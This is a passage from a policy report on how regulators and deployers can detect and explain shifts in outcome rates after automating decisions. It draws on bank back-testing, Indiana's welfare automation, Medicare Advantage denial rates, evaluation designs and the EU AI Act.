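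Without relief, the exceptions at the banks in the study would have raised capital requirements by $3.3 billion. Regulators feared that this would make the crisis worse, because banks that need more capital may sell assets into a falling market. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, first let banks keep the multiplier they had at the end of 2019. The agencies noted that finding the root cause of the exceptions might take more time, according to regreport.info's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020). Regulators later excluded every exception between March 6 and March 27.

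In 1996 the Committee had already accepted that a single sudden, lasting change in markets could cause many exceptions, and that the usual response might then be wrong, though only "under the most extraordinary circumstances".

March 2020 probably qualified. Abboud and colleagues tested several simple risk models on a portfolio split evenly among shares, US government bonds and corporate bonds. The best models had six exceptions in the quarter and the worst had 11, so the banks' average of 6.3 on far more complicated portfolios looks respectable. On March 12 the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices, rose by 24.9 points, compared with a 99th-percentile daily rise of 7.0 in the 2008 financial crisis. Most of the other measures in the study also moved more in a day than they had in 2008. This is notable because US rules already required banks to calculate a second, "stressed" value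 at risk from the most turbulent period in their data, which was almost always 2008.

The case for the banks' models is somewhat weaker than it looks. Abboud and colleagues point out that banks had tended to set value at risk too high in the years around the 2008 crisis. If they were still doing so in 2020, they should have had fewer exceptions than the simple models, but they had about as many. Other research they cite found that trading desks' models were slow to reflect new information during the crash. The study also came from the Federal Reserve, which had granted the relief. The banks made money on trading overall because their gains from trades within the day exceeded the losses on positions they already held.

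Regulators elsewhere gave relief differently. In Britain, firms could offset the rise in their capital requirement from a higher multiplier by reducing a separate charge for risks that their models leave out, under the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020). The Bank of England's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) gives the example of a firm with a model-based requirement of 1,000 and a separate charge of 400. Nine exceptions raise its multiplier from 3 to 3.85 and the requirement to 1,283. The separate charge falls by the same 283, to 117, so the total stays at 1,400. The European Central Bank instead cut the part of the multiplier that supervisors set for each bank and planned to review the cut after six months, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Announces Capital Requirements Relief for Market Risk*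 (2020).

Excluding every exception in the US window also excused exceptions that bad models had caused. A more selective rule would have excused only as many exceptions as a reasonable benchmark model would have produced. If the benchmark had produced six, a bank with ten would still have had to account for four.

The same reasoning weakens UnitedHealthcare's argument that federal criteria required greater scrutiny. CVS was subject to the same criteria and its post-acute denial rate stayed fairly stable, so the criteria can't explain much of the rise in UnitedHealthcare's rate.

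However, an insurance regulator would take a risk by excusing every rise in denials that insurers share. If a contractor as large as naviHealth changed its software, denials could rise at many insurers at once, which would look like a common shock. In 2020 bank regulators could confirm the shock from market prices, which no bank's model had produced. An insurance regulator would need similar outside evidence, such as hospital records showing that patients had changed.

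### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The losses came from the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, held by the bank's Chief Investment Office, where Bruno Iksil built up positions so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which later examined the Medicare Advantage denials, published its findings on the losses in 2013.

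The office exceeded its value-at-risk limit four days in a row in January 2012, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On January 30 it switched to a new model, which immediately appeared to halve value at risk. The bank soon discovered that it had not implemented the new model properly and went back to the old one. Over the first quarter, traders and their managers also disregarded several other risk measures and limits.

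These breaches differed from back-testing exceptions because a limit caps the estimate of risk, whereas an exception is a loss larger than the estimate. But the limits were a kind of trigger, and the subcommittee traced what happened after breaches. Staff routinely reported them to managers, and the bank "largely ignored" them or ended them by raising the limit, according to a passage that Common Dreams (2013) reproduces. No breach led to an in-depth review or an immediate duty to reduce risk. Instead, traders, risk staff and analysts often attacked the accuracy of the measures and proposed model changes that would lower the results.

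The staff may have believed some of their criticisms, just as Mid Staffordshire's managers had a real coding problem to point to. The warning sign was that the new method arrived while the old one showed risk above the limit, and the new figure was below it. A simple safeguard is to run both methods side by side for some months. Likewise, an insurer that redefined what counts as a denial would have to report figures under both definitions for a year, and a regulator would apply the trigger to the old definition until it had examined the new one.

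Back-testing might have exposed the new model fairly quickly. If the old estimate was right and results followed the normal distribution, losses would exceed half of that estimate on about 12% of days, and five exceptions would take about two months on average. But under US rules the count covers the whole bank, so profits elsewhere could hide losses in one office. The Committee advised testing separate units to address this problem, which a supervisor who followed only the bank-wide count would have missed.

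### Guidance on other bank models

Banks also use models to decide on loans, detect fraud and value assets, and no capital multiplier applies to errors in those. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the OCC, was the main official advice in the United States for 15 years. Among other checks, it asked banks to compare a model's output with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. If a model predicts that 30 of 1,000 borrowers will default and 50 do, the difference is about 3.7 standard errors, so the bank should look for the cause. The guidance asked banks to set thresholds of acceptable error in advance, and said that if results consistently fell outside them, adjusting or rebuilding the model "is warranted".

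On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that advice, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Outcomes analysis remains, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now states only that changes to a model that misses its thresholds "may be warranted". Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

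The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and other AI models. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask banks how they use AI, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

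The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and it covers credit decisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may set their own measures and thresholds based on how much harm a system could do and how much its results normally vary. The framework creates no enforceable requirements.

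Neither document requires a bank to tell a supervisor when its loan refusals jump after it automates lending decisions. Outcomes analysis might not reveal a problem either, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a new model turned away thousands of creditworthy applicants, defaults among the remaining borrowers might fall, and the model would appear to have improved.

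### A known target

A supervisor can check a bank's value-at-risk figure against a known rate. The bank has said that losses will exceed the figure on 1% of days, so 250 days should bring two or three exceptions. Denial rates have no such benchmark, because nobody knows what share of rehabilitation requests an insurer ought to deny. A rate of 10% could be too high at one insurer and too low at another. A trigger can only compare an insurer's rate with its own past rate or with other insurers' rates, and those may be wrong too.

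A bank's model also doesn't influence the market results used to test it, whereas insurance decisions often affect the outcomes used to test them. In the case involving nH Predict, an algorithm that projects how much care patients will need, the patient's lawyer said that the denial came just as the projected stay ended. If patients leave when the insurer stops paying, their stays will match the predictions, and the algorithm will look accurate in a back-test even if they needed to stay longer. Banks can avoid a similar problem by calculating what an unchanged portfolio would have earned. No one can calculate how long a patient would have stayed with continued coverage, although the stays of patients who won their appeals give some indication.

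A regulator could set a target for wrongful denials instead of all denials, for example that no more than 5% of an insurer's denials should fail a review by independent physicians. An insurer at that limit would average 12 or 13 wrongful denials in a random sample of 250. At the 13% rate that the Inspector General found among denials from 2019, the sample would contain about 32, far more than chance could explain. The regulator could sort these counts into green, yellow and red zones, much as bank supervisors do with exceptions. The physicians would still disagree about some files, so the regulator would need two of them to read each one and would have to publish how often they disagreed.

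## Indiana's welfare automation and how to show that automation caused a shift

A trigger can show that denials rose after an organisation automated its decisions, but not that the automation caused the rise. Indiana is a rare case in which researchers could estimate the effect of automation, because the state automated welfare offices in only some counties.

### Fifty-nine counties out of 92

In December 2006 Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications and renewals for food aid, cash aid for poor families with children, and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Governor Mitch Daniels hoped to reduce fraud and costs. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The state kept the final decision on eligibility, much as the Medicare Advantage insurers say that only people can deny care.

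Before the change, each family had a local caseworker who guided it through the paperwork. Afterwards, people applied online or by phone, and a computerised queue assigned each task to whichever worker was free. This was automation in a broad sense, because forms, scanners and call centres replaced personal help, but software did not judge the applications.

The system worked badly from the start. Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that the backlog of unprocessed or lost documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One missing document could cause a denial, and the notices did not identify the problem. Call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denials to make their work look timely.

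IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 and ended the contract that December, when it moved decisions back to local offices. By then 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, with 48% of the caseload, had switched to the system.

An early warning came from Delaware County, one of the first counties to get the system. According to The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*, the number of households on food aid there had fallen by more than 7% by February 2008, while requests for food aid rose 4% across the state. The state extended the system to 47 more counties over the next three months. A rule requiring the state to explain such a fall before each expansion might have spared many of those counties.

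Afterwards Daniels called the plan a "flawed concept", while IBM blamed unexpected economic, political and natural events. The trial judge thought both sides were at fault and awarded IBM $52 million. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court upheld a $125 million award to Indiana for IBM's breach of contract (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2019).

IBM's explanation had some basis. A recession began in December 2007 and floods hit the state in 2008, and both could change how many people applied for benefits. The Nation reports that denials rose 54% compared with the previous three years, but part of that increase may reflect more applications.

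### Difference-in-differences

The counties without IBM's system went through the same recession, so they can show roughly what would have happened without the automation. The difference-in-differences method subtracts their change from the change in the automated counties:

$$\text{effect} = (A_1 - A_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

Here $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the outcomes in the automated counties before and after the change, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the outcomes in the comparison counties. Suppose 10,000 people receive food aid in each group before the change. A year later, the number is 9,700 in the automated counties and 11,400 in the comparison counties. A before-and-after comparison shows a loss of 300 people, or 3%. The difference-in-differences estimate is −300 − 1,400 = −1,700, which puts the automated counties 15% below the 11,400 they would otherwise have reached.

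Wu and Meyer had monthly records on nearly 3 million people who received benefits in Indiana, linked to their tax records. Because counties joined at different times, they used a regression that applies the same idea month by month:

$$\log y_{ct} = \mu_c + \lambda_t + \delta D_{ct} + \beta X_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

The outcome $y_{ct}$ is the number of people enrolled in county $c$ in month $t$. The term $\mu_c$ captures anything constant about a county, such as being poor, and $\lambda_t$ captures anything that affects all counties in a given month, such as a recession. $D_{ct}$ is 1 once the county has IBM's system and 0 otherwise, so $\delta$ is the effect of the system. $X_{ct}$ contains population figures that change over time, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is what remains unexplained.

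| Programme | Effect after one year | Average over three years | Effect after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid | −15% | −10.1% | −3%, not significant |
| Cash aid | −24% | −19.0% | none |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2% |

The six-year figures come from about four years after Indiana ended the contract. Cash aid enrolment had fully recovered by then, probably because few people stay on it for long and most recipients had joined after IBM left. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the automated counties.

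A trigger based only on falls in enrolment would have missed the effect on Medicaid. Enrolment did not drop sharply in any automated county, but grew more slowly than elsewhere. The recession also hid much of the damage to food aid. Six months after the change, the share of people on food aid had fallen by 10% in the first group of counties but by 3% or less in the later groups, where the recession was already bringing in new applicants.

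The method assumes that both groups of counties would have moved together without the automation. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. In Indiana, food aid rates in the two groups followed nearly parallel paths for about 18 years, through recessions and booms. Unemployment also moved in parallel, both before and after the rollout, which weakens IBM's argument about the economy. Leaving out the 26 counties that the floods hit hardest made little difference to the results.

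Wu and Meyer got similar results when they added border counties in neighbouring states to the comparison group. They also built a "synthetic" Indiana, a weighted blend of other states (mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky) whose food aid figures matched Indiana's before 2007. At the worst point, Indiana's figures were about 10% below those of the blend. The gap should be smaller than 15%, since about half of the state's caseload never went through IBM's system.

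Another check is whether enrolment changed in programmes that IBM did not handle, where automation should have had no effect. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely changed in the automated counties, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 2–3%. Local caseworkers may have been telling people about that programme, and losing them may have reduced enrolment. Or the automated counties may have been diverging from the others for some unrelated reason.

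The state did not choose the counties at random. It avoided its most populous areas at first, so the automated counties were smaller, poorer and more rural. Neighbouring counties also joined together, so the rollout was closer to a handful of separate events than to 59. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the effects on food aid and cash aid were still significant at the looser 10% level, but the effect on Medicaid was not. The evidence that automation cut food aid and cash aid is strong, but the evidence on Medicaid is weaker. Indiana hired a contractor and automated at the same time, so the estimates cover the combined effect of both changes.

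### Who lost benefits

The system affected applicants and renewing recipients differently. People who joined food aid in the automated counties had an average income before the rollout that was 8.9% lower than it would otherwise have been, which suggests that better-off applicants were more likely to give up or fail. People who left food aid had earlier incomes 7.9% lower than expected, were 5.1% more likely to have a disability, and had been on the programme 9.3% longer. The renewal process was therefore removing people who needed help more than those who usually leave.

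Wu and Meyer attribute this to differences between the people who apply and the people who renew. People who barely need help often apply once and drop out when the process becomes a nuisance, while those who need it most stay enrolled for years and must renew repeatedly, and some of them can't cope with a harder process.

The people still on food aid in Indiana were slightly poorer on average than before, so the state could have truthfully reported that its aid now went to needier people. Part of this change may even have been an improvement, because the share of food aid cases receiving too much money fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. But the averages did not show the harm at renewal, and a reviewer would have had to look separately at the people who left to see it.

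Renewals also explain why cash aid enrolment fell most. Families had to renew cash aid every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year. To rule out that cash aid recipients were simply more vulnerable, Wu and Meyer followed people who were receiving all three benefits in September 2007. Over the next three years, automation cut this group's cash aid enrolment by 11.5% and their food aid enrolment by 4.2%, but hardly affected their Medicaid enrolment. Because the comparison covers the same people, the difference must come from the programmes.

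A trigger that counts only rejected applications would miss most of this. Insurers also decide repeatedly whether a patient may stay longer in a nursing facility, but the denial rates the Senate subcommittee collected cover only admissions.

Denial rates also leave out people who never finish an application. Enrolment figures reflect their absence, because someone who hangs up after half an hour on hold is missing from the rolls just like someone whose application was denied. In insurance, the closest equivalent to enrolment is the number of days members spend in a type of facility per 1,000 members. CVS already tracked this in 2019, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. If hospitals stopped requesting care that they expected an insurer to refuse, the denial rate could fall even as members spent fewer days in facilities.

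### UnitedHealthcare compared with CVS

The same method gives a rough estimate for UnitedHealthcare, with CVS as the comparison group. From 2019 to 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose 11.2 percentage points, from 1.4% to 12.6%, while CVS's rose 0.9 points, from 18.8% to 19.7%. The estimated effect is 10.3 points, or about 28,000 additional denials in 2022. With 2020 as the baseline, when UnitedHealthcare's rate was 4.1% and CVS's was 19.0%, the estimate falls to 7.8 points, or about 21,000 denials.

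UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose by 2.7 points in 2020, before it switched this work to naviHealth in 2021, while CVS's rose by 0.2. Something was already pushing up UnitedHealthcare's denials, so the assumption that the two insurers' rates would have changed in parallel without the switch doesn't hold. The pandemic's temporary waivers also make 2020 a poor baseline.

CVS is also an imperfect comparison. In April 2021 it introduced Post-Acute Analytics, a system that used AI to monitor patients and reduce spending on skilled nursing. The system was first used in Ohio and Kentucky, and CVS had approved it for 16 states by late 2022. If it also led CVS to refuse more admissions, subtracting CVS's change would understate the effect of automation at UnitedHealthcare. The distortion is probably small, since the system seems to have focused on patients already in the facilities.

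The insurers' different starting rates also complicate the comparison. CVS denied skilled nursing requests about 13 times as often as UnitedHealthcare in 2019. If outside pressure had raised every insurer's denials by half, CVS's rate would have risen by 9.4 percentage points and UnitedHealthcare's by only 0.7, so the same relative increase would look like a large gap in percentage points. UnitedHealthcare could also argue that it was catching up with a stricter industry, because in 2022 it still denied a smaller share of these requests than CVS did.

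The comparison looks better for inpatient rehabilitation. The table shows how much more UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose than CVS's, in percentage points.

| Type of facility | 2019 to 2020 | 2019 to 2022 | 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | +2.5 | +10.3 | +7.8 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | −0.4 | +19.0 | +19.4 |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | −7.1 | +19.2 | +26.3 |

For inpatient rehabilitation, both insurers' denial rates fell by similar amounts in 2020. They started at similar levels (43.6% and 39.3%), and the choice of baseline hardly matters. After 2020 the rates diverged sharply. This is the best evidence in the subcommittee's data that something specific to UnitedHealthcare raised its denials in 2021 and 2022, although it relies on only one earlier year.

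The cause need not be software, since the method can't separate the effect of naviHealth's algorithm from the effects of its staff and training. The comparison also has only one insurer on each side, so it can't distinguish the effect of a new manager or policy at UnitedHealthcare from an effect of automation. Indiana had dozens of counties in each group, so one county's peculiarities mattered little.

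Regulators could do much better with figures for each state than with the national totals, which are all the subcommittee published. Because CVS rolled out Post-Acute Analytics gradually, state figures would have let regulators compare Ohio and Kentucky with the states that were still waiting for it. NaviHealth likewise introduced a programme to manage home health care for UnitedHealthcare's members in Georgia before other markets.

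### Checking for a mix shift

Before attributing a rise to automation, an investigator should check whether the kinds of requests changed. The check keeps the old mix of cases and applies the new denial rates to it:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \sum_k s_k \, r_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of requests for facility type $k$ in the earlier year, and $r_k$ is the denial rate for that type in the later year. In 2019 skilled nursing made up 83.6% of UnitedHealthcare's post-acute requests, inpatient rehabilitation 13.4% and long-term hospitals 3.0%. At the 2022 denial rates of 12.6%, 71.4% and 83.7%, this mix would give an overall denial rate of 10.5 + 9.6 + 2.5, or 22.6%. The actual 2022 rate was 22.7%, so the change in mix explains almost none of the rise from 8.7% in 2019.

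| Insurer and years | Rate in the first year | Actual later rate | Later rate with the first year's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, 2019 to 2022 | 8.7% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| CVS, 2019 to 2022 | 24.1% | 25.9% | 26.8% |
| Humana, 2019 to 2020 | 20.7% | 20.2% | 14.9% |

In the Humana row, the rate calculated with the 2019 mix of requests fell in 2020. This fall doesn't appear in the combined rate because skilled nursing had dropped from 72% of requests to 58%.

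The check accounts only for changes that the categories capture. If UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing patients had become less ill on average, more denials might have been justified, but grouping patients by three broad types of facility would not reveal this. An investigator would need each patient's diagnosis, age and physical condition to repeat the calculation in finer groups.

Adjusting for case mix can also remove part of the effect an investigator wants to measure. Suppose a new system is so strict about complex cases that doctors stop submitting them. The remaining requests are simpler, and the adjustment removes the effect of that change even though the system caused it. An investigator should therefore report both the adjusted and unadjusted rates, along with the number of requests per member.

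### What to record before automating

Most of these difficulties come from missing records, which a deployer can collect with little effort before it switches a system on.

Outcome rates should be recorded monthly for at least two years, for each service and each relevant group. Yearly totals gave the Senate subcommittee a single observation between 2019 and 2020, whereas monthly totals would have shown whether UnitedHealthcare's rise began with the pandemic. Keeping the individual decisions, as Indiana did, is better still because an investigator can regroup them later. Wu and Meyer could separate people who joined a programme from people who left it only because the records followed each person. The records should also cover renewals, appeals and withdrawn requests.

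Case mix means the characteristics of the cases, such as diagnosis or income. The deployer should record these the same way before and after the change. If the new software also extracts diagnoses from medical notes, for example, patients may appear sicker only because the software finds more diagnoses. Staff could measure this effect by also entering diagnoses the old way for a sample of cases.

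A deployer should keep dated copies of its criteria, staff instructions and targets, because past rules are easy to forget and hard to recover. It should also note outside changes such as the pandemic waivers. Humana revised the templates its reviewers used for denials several times in late 2019, so a baseline for that year mixes old and new wording. The deployer should also record when and where each version of the software went live. CVS described an automation project called Project Moses in a strategy presentation in March 2019, but did not put it into use until August 2020, and then only for some procedures. Dating the change from the presentation would therefore measure the wrong period.

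To measure accuracy, independent reviewers should reread a random sample of files before the change and a new sample after it, judging each decision without knowing the outcome. The samples need approvals as well as denials, because a system may raise the denial rate by catching requests that staff had wrongly approved. The Inspector General found that 13% of denials from 2019 were wrong. If the share of wrong denials is 13% before the change and 20% after it, two samples of 250 denials have only about a 55% chance of showing a significant difference, and two samples of 500 have about an 85% chance.

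*Accelerating health system innovation* reports that teams at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation already set targets for a new model relative to standard practice before they build it. A deployer that knows how often its staff are right can also tell whether a model that is right 90% of the time is an improvement.

### Designs for testing a new system

A baseline is only half of a comparison, and the way an organisation introduces a system determines what it can learn afterwards.

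| Design | What it compares | What can mislead it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Rates before and after the change | Anything else that changed | Keeping a baseline |
| Interrupted time series | Later rates and the earlier trend | Another change at the same moment | Many months of records |
| Staggered rollout | Places with the system and places still waiting | Places that would have diverged anyway | A slower launch |
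| Silent running | The system's output and what staff decide without it | People behaving differently once they see the output | Paying for a system before using it |
| Random holdout | Cases sent by lot to the old or the new process | Too few cases, or staff who carry habits across | Running two processes |

A before-and-after comparison is the easiest and weakest design. It is especially unreliable if an organisation automates after an unusually bad year, because extreme results tend to return toward the average on their own, as they did after hospital mortality alerts.

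An interrupted time series analysis compares later figures with an extension of the earlier trend. A line through UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing rates for 2019 and 2020 would reach 9.5% in 2022. The actual rate was 12.6%, so only 3.1 percentage points of the rise were unexpected. Two annual figures are far too few to establish a trend, though. With 24 monthly figures, an analyst could estimate the trend better and also allow for seasonal swings.

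A staggered rollout adds little work because most large systems are introduced in stages anyway. The organisation can make the evidence stronger by choosing at random which places go first. If Indiana had chosen its first 12 counties this way, differences in size and poverty would have mattered much less. The stages also need to be far enough apart for the results of one to come in before the next begins. Indiana left five months between the first and second groups of counties, but only two between the second and third.

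In silent running, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. This is a good way to expose models that only seemed to work. *The silent trial* describes a clinical model that scored 0.90 on past data but 0.50 on live patients, using a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Doctors were not using the model, so no patient was harmed. After the team corrected for changes in the data and added clinical information, the model scored 0.85 on the data from the first silent trial and 0.91 in a second trial.

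Such a collapse is probably unusual, but smaller drops seem common. The developers of *DEPLOYR*, software for running models inside a hospital's medical records, tested 12 models silently. Most scored several percentage points lower on live data than on past data, partly because information in the hospital's archive was not always available when the model made its prediction. The developers recommend basing the decision to launch on the silent results.

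Silent running is particularly useful for predictions that can make themselves come true, such as an insurer's forecast of how long a patient will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London in the first half of 2024. Clinicians could not see the predictions, so the actual stays were a fair test of them. An insurer could test a tool like nH Predict in the same way and use the results to justify the denial rate it declares in advance.

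The result of testing a model on old requests depends on which decisions count as correct. CVS used old requests to test models that approve inpatient admissions, and for several years used the models only to gather data. It counted a "mistake" whenever a model approved a request that CVS's staff thought the company should deny. The mistake rate for post-acute admissions was 5.2%, ten times the rate for acute hospital admissions. But because this test treats the staff's judgement as correct, it can't detect their wrongful denials, and some of the "mistakes" may have been approvals of patients who qualified for care.

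Silent running also can't show how people will respond to a system. UnitedHealthcare's 2021 model raised denials when clinicians worked with it, and silent running might not have predicted this. In Indiana, it would have been nearly useless because the damage came from call centres and lost paperwork.

A random holdout measures how people respond. The organisation sends some randomly chosen cases through the old process, so the two groups differ only by chance and in the process used. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported that doctors called back 861 women in the AI group and 817 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce (z is about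 1.1). Doctors found 244 cancers with AI support and 203 without it, and AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%. If the recall rate had jumped in the AI group, the trial would have shown that the new process was responsible.

An organisation can also withhold the tool from some staff instead of from some cases. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, first evaluated an AI adviser for its clinicians by reviewing cases in which they had received its feedback, and found some improvements in care. That review couldn't show what the clinicians would have done without the tool, so a later study compared clinicians with and without access to it. Withholding the tool from some staff also prevents reviewers from applying what they learn from it to the holdout cases.

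A large insurer could use a small holdout. If UnitedHealthcare had sent a random 5% of its 2022 skilled nursing requests, about 13,600, to reviewers without the new tools, it would have had more than a 90% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. The main objection is that two similar patients might get different answers, which would be unfair. But both processes would have to apply the same coverage rules, so if their answers differ, at least one is probably making mistakes that the insurer would otherwise miss.

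### When nobody kept a baseline

Investigators can often reconstruct past outcome rates because organisations keep records for payment and accounting. The Senate subcommittee asked for data in 2023 and obtained denial rates back to 2019. Wu and Meyer published their study more than 13 years after Indiana ended the contract, using records the state kept to run its programmes. They could also add people's incomes because other agencies had kept tax files.

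Reviewers can still measure the accuracy of past decisions if the case files survive. The Inspector General's 2022 report, for example, reviewed denials from 2019. Reviewers can read files from before and after the launch in random order, without knowing which process produced each decision. If the deployer has archived the software, it can also run the program on requests from before the launch and count how often its answers differ from staff decisions. Those requests must include only what staff knew at the time, or the comparison will unfairly favor the software.

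Switching a system off can provide further evidence. Food aid in Indiana's automated counties began to recover at about the time IBM agreed to a plan to correct its performance, which supports the view that the system caused the fall. But Medicaid enrolment had not fully recovered four years after the contract ended, so an organisation that switches its software off can't assume that its rates will return to their old level. Its staff may also have lost the habit of judging cases without the software.

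Without a comparison group, nobody can estimate how many people would have applied under the old process but gave up under the new one. Informal instructions are also rarely preserved. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that pressure on employees to follow an algorithm is unlikely to appear in computer code or official communications.

A regulator without an insurer's earlier records could compare the insurer with others, but that might miss the change. UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of skilled nursing requests in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022. Without the 2019 figure, the 2022 rate would have looked ordinary, because it fell between Humana's 6.3% and CVS's 19.7% for that year.

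## What AI laws ask of deployers when outcomes change

An AI law could require deployers to record their outcome rates before they automate, keep measuring them afterwards and explain any large change. The table compares some of the main European and American rules on those points. None sets a numerical threshold or requires deployers to explain a shift in their outcome rates.

| Rule | Baseline | Continuing measurement | Threshold | Who must explain what, and to whom |
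|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | none | yes, following the developer's instructions | none | deployer reports risks and serious incidents to the developer and authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | none | yes, by the developer | none | nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | none | no | none | developer reports a serious incident to a national authority and investigates it |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | none | no | none | deployer explains one decision to the person affected |
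| US memorandum M-25-21 | testing and an impact assessment before launch | yes | none | federal agency publishes any exemptions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | none | no | none | deployer explains one decision to the person affected |
| California employment rules | none, but four years of records | no | none | employer answers in court, if someone sues |
| Insurance regulators' model bulletin | none | through general controls | none | insurer answers its state regulator, on request |

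### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the developer, or "provider", writes. A provider can state how accurate its software should be, but it doesn't know what share of claims a particular benefits office refused before buying the software. Unless the instructions require the office to record that share, the office could follow them exactly and never notice that refusals had risen. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following existing rules on their internal governance.

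Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. This minimum is too short to compare one year with the next, and the logs contain nothing from before the software was introduced.

If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the national authority and stop using the system. Having to stop gives a deployer a reason not to look closely at a doubtful rise in refusals. Maryland's insurers only have to write an explanation, so they have much less to lose by admitting to a rise.

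Providers must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance while it is in use, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 72*. Deployers may provide the data. This resembles trend reporting for medical devices, but AI providers don't have to declare an expected rate or report an increase above it. The Commission must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a template, by September 2, 2027. The template could include fields for expected outcome rates and the size of change that would lead a provider to question a deployer. But it would not be binding, because a July 2026 amendment removed the requirement for a mandatory one, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains.

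### A rise in refusals without a reportable incident

The AI Act's strongest duty to explain applies after a "serious incident", in which a system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires the provider to report the incident within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases, and then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it informs the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A trigger law could usefully include the same rule, because an insurer that replaces its software after denials rise may destroy the best evidence of why they rose.

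Suppose a benefits office decides 20,000 disability claims a year and refuses 10% of them. It buys software to advise its staff, and the refusal rate rises to 13%, adding 600 refusals a year. Losing a benefit is not an injury and is hard to describe as damage to property. If refusals rise equally for men and women and for every ethnic group, there may be no discrimination to report. If the office chose a stricter setting, the software has not malfunctioned either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a system not working as intended or falling short of its provider's stated performance.

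Even if some of the refused people became seriously ill as a result, it would be hard to show that the software caused the harm. Under the draft guidance, a system causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred, without it. If the software led staff to refuse 600 people on top of those they would have refused anyway, it caused only 600 of the 2,600 refusals, or 23%. Nobody can tell which 600, so any one person would probably have been refused without it. On this reasoning, the refusal rate would have to double before the software was more likely than not to have caused any given refusal. UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing denials passed that point, since 89% of those in 2022 were beyond what the 2019 rate would have produced, but that would matter only if software had caused the whole rise.

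The draft guidance treats some patterns across many people as incidents. Its examples include recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. It also lists "significant drops in accuracy" among possible incidents and malfunctions, but these are reportable only if they lead to one of the serious harms. The Commission could add an unexplained jump in refusals to its examples when it finishes the guidance, which was due in August 2025. The final version was still unpublished in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

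### Explanations for individuals

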